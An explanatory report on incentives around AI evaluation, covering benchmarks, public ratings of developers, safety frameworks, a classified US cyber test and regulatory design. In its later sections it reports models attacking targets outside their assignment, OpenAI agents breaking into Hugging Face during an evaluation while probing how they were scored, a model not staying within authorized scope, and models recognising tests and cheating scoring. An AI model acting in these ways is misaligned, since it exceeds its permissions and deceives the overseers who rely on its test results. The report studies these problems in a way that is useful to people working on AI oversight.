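Truong and colleagues applied their model to data from MMLU-Pro, a large set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They took the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions and used a statistical method to describe each question by the mix of eight underlying skills it required. From this they built a pool of 400 tasks. Their simulated evaluator knew only 90 of them, which covered four of the eight skills.

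The developers were also simulated, and each had a fixed budget to divide among the eight skills, so improving one meant giving up some of another. When the evaluator published its tasks, developers neglected the four skills the evaluator didn't know about, and publishing more tasks of the same kind didn't help. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, developers that knew about more skills and had more tasks to practise on built models close to the best possible one.

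Without correction, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many public benchmarks operate.

The experiment shows that the model's predictions hold when the tasks resemble real exam questions instead of abstract symbols, but not how AI developers respond to private benchmarks. Nobody trained an AI model or observed a company's decisions, and the researchers chose both the developers' beliefs and the fixed budget that forces a trade-off between skills. Testing the main claim would require making a public benchmark private for only some developers or subjects, then measuring abilities that neither version had covered.

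## Public ratings of developers' conduct

Some academic groups and nonprofits rate AI developers on how much they disclose and how carefully they work, whereas leaderboards rank models.

A rater writes a list of questions, called *indicators*, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. The rater then gathers evidence from public documents or the company itself, turns the answers into a score, and publishes it. A hospital might prefer the AI supplier with the better grade, a researcher might turn down a job at a company that failed, and a legislator might quote the results in a hearing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) aims to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" because competition may reward profits over safety.

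A public rating uses a score as a proxy for a developer's conduct, but the score carries no fixed consequence. A poor score harms a developer only if customers, staff or legislators act on it.

### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The main recurring rating of AI developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford. A "foundation model" is a large general-purpose model. The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover the resources used to build the company's main model, the model itself, and how people use it.

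*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to encourage developers to share more. It scored ten companies on publicly available information and let them dispute the results. The 2024 edition kept the same indicators but asked companies to write their own reports, which could include facts they had never published. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), replaced or revised most of the indicators. The researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven agreed to write reports. One that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports on six more companies themselves.

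| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the evidence | Indicators | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies (7), researchers (6) | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 | 95 |

The companies, the questions and the source of the evidence all changed between these averages, so the apparent rise and fall in the industry's openness may partly reflect those changes.

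### The same companies over time

Six companies appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |
| Average | 35.8 | 43.0 | +7.2 |

Almost all of the rise in the average comes from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells mainly to businesses. The other five companies averaged 38.0 in 2023, 49.6 in 2024 and 38.4 in 2025, losing nearly all of their 2024 gain.

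The fall in the overall average from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. With AI21 Labs again left out, the average for the other eight fell from about 53 to 47, a drop of 6 points instead of 17. The four companies that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 and pulled the overall average down.

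A company could also lose points without disclosing any less, because the researchers made some indicators stricter. Under the old rules, a developer could get a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other indicators became easier. For example, a developer that didn't know how much energy its training had used could now get the point by saying so and naming the cloud company that knew.

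In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. Companies can reveal facts that outsiders can't find, but the gap may also arise because secretive companies are less willing to write a report. To check the second explanation, Wan and colleagues compared scores on six indicators that depend on public material, such as a change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5, so the report-writers seem to be somewhat more open anyway. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which could account for some or all of the 5 points it lost between those editions.

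The clearest evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped disclosing specific facts they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. None of this was in their 2025 disclosures, which covered newer models.

In 2025, only IBM and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, disclosed how much compute they used in the final training run. Regulators need this figure to apply a compute threshold. Google told the researchers that the figure, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic's entry lists the missing information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. IBM and Writer had less to protect, since each reported that its model cost $10 million or less.

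### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades safety practices as well as disclosure. For the fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators. Seven outside experts used this evidence to give each company a letter grade in each of six areas. The experts decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

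| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The best grade for "existential safety", which includes a company's strategy for keeping control of highly advanced AI, was a D+.

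Small changes in these grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a gap that small is within the reviewers' normal disagreement. It also added two indicators in 2026, on military use of AI and on how companies respond to serious incidents, so a company could have lost marks for conduct that earlier editions did not consider.

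eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the letter grades do not certify how safe a particular model is in use.

### Promises to the White House

Other raters have scored companies against promises they made to governments. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more had joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders look for flaws in their models, protect model weights (the models' parameters) from theft, and report publicly on what their models can do.

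Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored 16 companies using only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies met 53 percent of the indicators on average, from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 percent of their decisions, compared with 89 percent in the 2025 transparency index. Agreement was lower partly because the commitments were vague; it was hard to say, for instance, what a company had to do to "protect children".

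A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. At least ten of the companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

A high score can be just as misleading. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, although half of the 16 didn't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

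Companies have also published accounts of how they kept these promises. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because they counted only the sharing of information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

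### Promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a framework existed by then. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks that September. By late 2025 there were 12. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies that signed, including all three from China, had still not published one.

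Many of the new documents were thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices already in its rivals' frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues argue that the commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its promises.

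The ratings were based only on what companies wrote, so a developer could raise its score by writing a more detailed framework without testing its models any more carefully.

### New documents and new practices

Whether publishing a document counts as a real response to a rating depends on the rating's purpose. The transparency index is meant to make information public, so a developer that publishes its true training compute has responded as intended. A safety rating uses documents only as a proxy for conduct, so publishing one is not enough by itself.

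| Indicator | What earns credit | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (transparency index) | Publishing the figure | How safely the company trains its models |
| Whistleblowing policy (AI Safety Index) | Publishing a clear policy | Whether employees dare to use it |
| Survey engagement (AI Safety Index) | Answering the institute's questions | Every practice the survey asks about |
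| Sharing information with government (White House study) | An agreement that gives government testers access | What the company does with their findings |
| Safety benchmarks (AI Safety Index) | Good scores on published tests | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |

At a rough count, a company could largely meet at least eight of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators by publishing a document, signing a pledge or answering a survey. These include signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

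The institute partly guards against this by assessing the same subject with several indicators. For whistleblowing, it has separate indicators for whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. Meta's policy was reasonably good, but the institute judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company.

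A company can't meet some indicators with a well-written policy alone, because they require cooperation from someone outside the company. In the White House study, only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

### Whether ratings change conduct

Ratings have led companies to disclose more, at least for a while. In the 2024 transparency index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of this information was easy to provide, such as a statement that the company had not used human workers to create training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) attributes improvement to the index together with other interventions. Companies probably would not have published these facts in the index's own report format that spring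 if nobody had asked. But most of the improvement did not last at the five large companies scored in every edition.

Survey participation shows a similar pattern. Three of seven companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's questions by July 2025, according to its *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Five of nine had done so a year later. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, which suggests that a rating can't keep a company answering once the company stops caring about it.

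There is little sign that ratings have changed how companies develop AI. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development under certain conditions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding, but a company may prefer bad press to losing ground to a competitor. These retreats don't prove that the institute's index had no effect, since the companies might have retreated further without it.

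Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025, which fits this explanation.

Business customers seem to put more pressure on developers than consumers do. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards. IBM, which scored 95, advertises its models as trustworthy. It also wrote almost every answer in the format of the researchers' examples. The index probably gave IBM a convenient way to show customers the openness they already wanted, which is a weaker effect than making a reluctant company disclose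 more.

The best evidence about campaigners comes from outside AI development. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Kogen examined an index that rates telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements information they could use. This supports one step in the mechanism but doesn't establish how much the companies changed.

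### Ratings and laws at the same time

New laws make the effect of ratings harder to isolate. California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, so ratings may not have influenced a framework that first appeared after that date. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

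Companies that had at least partly signed the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, scored 11 points higher on the 2025 transparency index than those that hadn't. But there are so few companies in the comparison that removing IBM alone cuts the gap to about 4 points. Wan and colleagues doubt that the code had raised scores yet, because the EU published it midway through their work on the index. The code may already have influenced what companies wrote about, since Google added harmful manipulation to its framework after the code listed it as a risk.

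The next edition of the transparency index will be even harder to interpret. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues designed their new indicators to match the EU's template for that summary. Scores should rise as companies comply with the law, even if none of them cares about the index. A fairer test of the index's influence would use indicators that no law covers, such as how a company divides its compute among its teams.

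Ratings may also affect developers by influencing legislation. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 index contributed to the AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. If so, some of the disclosure the AI Act now requires is partly an effect of the index, even though someone comparing individual companies would attribute it entirely to the law.

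## Safety tests that decide whether a model is released

In a safety framework, a developer announces in advance what it will do if its own tests go badly. The framework is therefore supposed to work even if no one else acts on the results, whereas a bad public rating hurts a developer only if other people act on it. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), recalls developing the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They wanted to create "forcing functions", hoping that a company that had promised not to train a stronger model without certain safeguards would hurry to build them.

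### From threshold to decision

The process starts with a written capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Staff test new models with quick sets of questions and sometimes with slower studies, such as laboratory trials, then judge whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards. For this threshold, they include classifiers (separate AI models that screen requests and answers), limits on who can use the model without the classifiers, and protection against theft of the model. A company whose safeguards aren't ready can delay the release or restrict it to customers it trusts.

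The developer has to use its judgement throughout, beginning with the wording of the threshold. Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in October 2024 and has revised or replaced it four times since. One version described a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In February 2026 this became a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling progress itself, which is harder. In April Anthropic specified that it meant doubling progress. In July it added that the threshold doesn't cover cases where progress stays level only because AI tools offset a slowdown elsewhere.

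The developer also decides how hard to test. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, for example by letting it reason at length or make several attempts and keeping the best. If a model succeeds on 20 percent of single attempts at a task, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 89 percent of the time. If the threshold is a 50 percent success rate, a developer that allows one attempt would conclude that the model is safely below it, while a developer that allows ten would conclude that the model is above it.

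In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Its first policy had specified using 1 percent of compute for elicitation. The second replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort of a potential attacker. The new requirement is closer to the purpose of the test, but much harder for an outsider to check.

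The timing of tests also matters, because developers keep improving a model after its last full test. Anthropic used to repeat its full tests after three months' worth of such improvements. It extended this to six months' worth because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve the tests.

Evaluators can also test a model with its safeguards off, to measure its underlying ability, or on, to measure what a customer could do. TNW reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to. This is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show how often the filtered product would do the same.

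### When the results are unclear

Anthropic expected its thresholds to be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but when it announced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that an amateur could use the models to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

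When test results are unclear, a developer can choose the answer it prefers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's concern that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic says it applied safeguards even when it was unsure whether they were needed. It activated a stronger set, called ASL-3, in May 2025, and says the policy led it to develop better classifiers for requests about chemical and biological weapons. If so, an incentive the company imposed on itself changed what it did. Anthropic also says it could apply these safeguards at reasonable cost, so the case doesn't show how it would interpret an ambiguous result if caution meant stopping work.

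A case from early 2026 is harder to judge. If a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic's old policy required the company to explain the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and how it had reduced them. In its log of policy changes on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that ruling out that a model had reached it was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later.

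The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its conclusion about the threshold. Anthropic therefore did much of the work that the threshold would have required, but avoided publicly declaring that a model had crossed it.

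### How Anthropic's framework has changed

The table lists the main revisions in Anthropic's published log and shows whether each one made the company's duties stricter.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after six months' worth of improvements instead of three | Looser |
| October 2024 | A threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt now triggers more testing instead of safeguards | Looser |
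| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that advances AI research | Stricter |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Pause pledge removed, regular risk reports added | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
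| April 2026 | A trust with oversight powers can demand outside review of risk reports | Stricter |

Counting these changes is not very informative because they differ so much in importance. Several also have a plausible technical reason. Anthropic excluded insiders from the security standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3, which looks convenient. It explained that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that the few employees able to steal one would hardly change that risk.

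The February 2026 revision was the most important. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build those safeguards in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment and divided the company's safeguards into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, including keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The second covers stronger measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs but says it can't promise to adopt alone.

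Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused development to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It also argued that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards in place alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which the highest level of protection against theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept its old structure by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

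In its current policy, Anthropic still promises delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

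Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. This situation worries the company most and is probably the most likely. Since April 2026 the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause in other circumstances, but every company is free to do that.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the first version already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, but it now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

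Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. But they never thought a pause was likely, and they would rather the company be honest about its constraints than make a promise it would not have kept. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was harsher, describing the company as basically giving up on hard commitments.

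The collective action problem is real, but a company that simply didn't want to lose customers would cite it too. Either motive would lead Anthropic to drop the pledge, so outsiders can't tell the motive from that decision. Its lobbying is a better test, because a company that believes only common rules can solve the problem should spend heavily to get them. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has taken some steps but done less than its own argument implies.

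### Rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI's commitments also depend on what its competitors do. Since April 2025, its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has let it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

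The argument for such a clause is that withholding a dangerous ability achieves less once anyone can get it elsewhere. But one careless release can then lead several companies to loosen their rules. Each would be responding to the others, and each could truthfully report that it had added little to the existing risk. OpenAI's most useful condition is therefore the public announcement, because outsiders can check whether it happened.

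The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that other companies besides Anthropic have also retreated from promises to pause. But their finding doesn't account for what the companies added, such as Anthropic's risk reports, so it doesn't show whether the frameworks have become weaker overall.

### Cautious ratings and the release of Astra

There is also evidence that developers accept burdens because of their tests. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must also cover its development.

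OpenAI has treated models as High without proof that they had reached that level, for biology with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The GPT-5.3-Codex release led to a complaint about whether the company had followed its own framework. A High rating costs OpenAI money because it has to run filters and monitor users, and the filters will sometimes block legitimate customers. But the rating also advertises that the model is powerful, and it protects the company from the accusation that it ignored a danger.

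On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

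The highest danger rating in OpenAI's framework delayed and restricted Astra but did not keep it off the market. OpenAI could still sell the model for ordinary programming and office work, so the delay and restrictions cost the company much less than withholding it would have.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that summer. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation, and another incident would have been very damaging. It had also seen the American government shut off a competitor's models. The framework may have determined what kind of restrictions OpenAI chose, but the company would probably have tightened its controls even without a framework.

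OpenAI's reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the more expensive one. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model to the public in October because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

Safety may not have been OpenAI's only motive for holding the model back. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have seen the model as a defective product. The company was also facing a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might have made the same decision even if it had never written a capability threshold, because the problem was the model's behaviour, whereas the framework's High and Critical levels describe abilities.

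These cases suggest that developers comply most readily when a safeguard affects one part of a product, such as answers about biology or hacking. They have weakened promises that could stop the whole business. GPT-6.1 Astra is the exception, and that case would be stronger evidence if OpenAI published the test results and its reasons for the decision.

### A classified test in the United States

Until 2026, developers in the United States chose their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave part of that job to the government. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide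 which models count as a "covered frontier model". The order sets no compute threshold, and the part on this process doesn't mention biological weapons.

The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary scheme. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the limit applies only to the period before the partners get access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

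The order expressly rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing or approval, and it does not require safeguards for covered models. On paper, the test has almost no consequence, and developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers refuse to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

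In practice, the government has had more influence than this suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that in the order's first two months, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks. De Mooy thinks developers probably cooperated because they expected resistance to be worse for them. If so, developers are responding more to the government's power over their business than to the scheme's formal terms.

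The White House finished its AI testing framework by its 1 August deadline but kept it secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones.

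The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the government's civilian testing centre had also stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked it to report informally to the White House, which raises questions about its independence. Six companies have signed a separate voluntary accord with the administration, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says commits them to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

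### Whether a threshold should be secret

Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder for developers to aim just below it. Suppose the government covers any model that scores 60 or more on a cyber test, and a developer's model scores 63. If the threshold is public, the developer can be certain of escaping coverage by lowering the score by four points. If the developer knows only that the threshold lies between 40 and 80, with every value equally likely, the same reduction lowers its chance of being covered from 57.5 to 47.5 percent, so the reduction is worth only a tenth as much to the developer.

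This advantage shrinks with use. Under the order, officials can share their assessments with developers, and developers can ask about models they are still building. A developer learns a little more about where the line is from each answer, just as it does from each round of a private benchmark in the model by Truong and colleagues. The officials could move the line from time to time, but that would make it even harder for developers to plan.

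The main drawback of a secret threshold is unpredictability. A developer can't budget for a review if it doesn't know which models the government will review, and its customers can't tell whether a service they depend on might disappear. A careful developer may want to build safeguards before it reaches the threshold, but it can't if it doesn't know which abilities count, so secrecy can discourage real safety work as well as gaming.

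Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to treat companies unequally. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in comments quoted by Tom's Hardware that the power to help choose trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The government had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. If officials covered one company's model but not a rival's equally capable one, neither the public nor that company could prove it.

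De Mooy would publish the threshold and keep the test methods classified. American export controls have long worked this way, with public limits on encryption and computing hardware. But publishing a limit lets companies design products just below it, and Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall 1.3 percent below one. De Mooy accepts that a fixed number is only a screen, and would pair it with tests of dangerous abilities and the power to update the criteria.

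She also proposes that the government give each developer a written explanation, allow appeals to another authority, and let the developer release its model if the review isn't finished by the deadline. The deadline would stop officials from blocking a model by delaying the review, but it would reward developers for cooperating slowly. The government could prevent this by not counting the time it spends waiting for the developer.

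Semafor's columnist defends some of the secrecy. He argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there isn't much of a test to hide. He sees the review as mainly useful for warning the government early about new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to classify what the testers find, but a weaker reason to conceal how long a review can last or whether a company can appeal.

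### When unsafe providers stay out by choice

A government could also design a testing rule that makes providers with unsafe models not want to enter the market. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible. (This is not the Singh who studied Chatbot Arena.) In the paper's formal model, providers know more about their AI models than the regulator does. Each provider pays a fee to enter the market, and what it may earn there depends on how its model performs in tests.

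In one experiment, the fee is 15 and the most a provider can earn is 250. A provider that earns the full 250 if it passes a test and nothing if it fails will break even if it passes 6 percent of the time, since 6 percent of 250 is 15. The rule works if every unsafe provider expects to pass no more often than that and every safe provider expects to pass more often. Unsafe providers then stay out because they don't expect to profit, and safe ones take part, without the regulator having to inspect the inside of anyone's model.

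The main result is, roughly, that a safety requirement can support such a rule only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. Otherwise, a provider can combine two unsafe models into a service that meets the requirement.

Suppose a service must score above 70 on both biology safety and cyber safety. One model scores 95 on biology and 60 on cyber, and another scores the reverse, so each fails. A service that sends half its users to each model at random averages 77.5 on both and passes, although neither model is any safer. This is a problem for the checklists regulators often use, which require a provider to pass every item, because a mixture of models that each fail can pass.

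The regulator could refuse every result that a mixture of failing models could produce, but it would then also refuse an honest provider whose single model scores 77.5 on both tests. Or it could require an average of 80 across the two tests, which the mixture would not reach. A model that scores 95 on biology and 66 on cyber would then pass, so the regulator would have to accept that strength in one area can make up for weakness in the other.

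Singh and colleagues tested these ideas in small experiments. In a simulation, a regulator that checked separately for three forbidden patterns of results gave a licence to a provider that mixed all three, but a regulator that also ruled out mixtures did not. In another experiment, with bird image classifiers, a provider could not earn back its fee with a model that relied too much on the background, while a better model reached the maximum.

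The result will be harder to apply to frontier developers because they can earn so much. With a fee of $20 million and possible revenue of $10 billion, an unsafe developer would enter with more than a 0.2 percent chance of passing. Few tests of dangerous abilities are that accurate, so the fee, or an equivalent penalty, would have to be far larger. The model also leaves out unsafe developers that would enter at a loss to win the race to powerful AI.

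### Models that recognise a test

All of these rules assume that a model will behave the same way after a test as it did during it. That can be false even if the developer is honest. A model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, or show less ability than it has. Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't guarantee its case against sabotage, partly because models may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

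A large enough penalty can deter people at a company from gaming a safety test. It won't directly change a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because that behaviour comes from training, possibly without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. A penalty could still help by giving the company a reason to look for the problem, make its tests more realistic, and compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

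The two can overlap. A developer that suspects its model recognises tests, but accepts the good results without checking, benefits from behaviour it didn't design. An outside evaluator would see the same misleading score either way, and would need the developer's internal records to tell who was responsible.

Models also cheat in tests, for instance by looking for a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack found that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their evaluation was scored. Such cheating makes it hard to tell how capable a model is.

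METR usually measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each calculated with a different treatment of cheating, and said that the figures were not robust. To see why the treatment matters, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks at each of three lengths.

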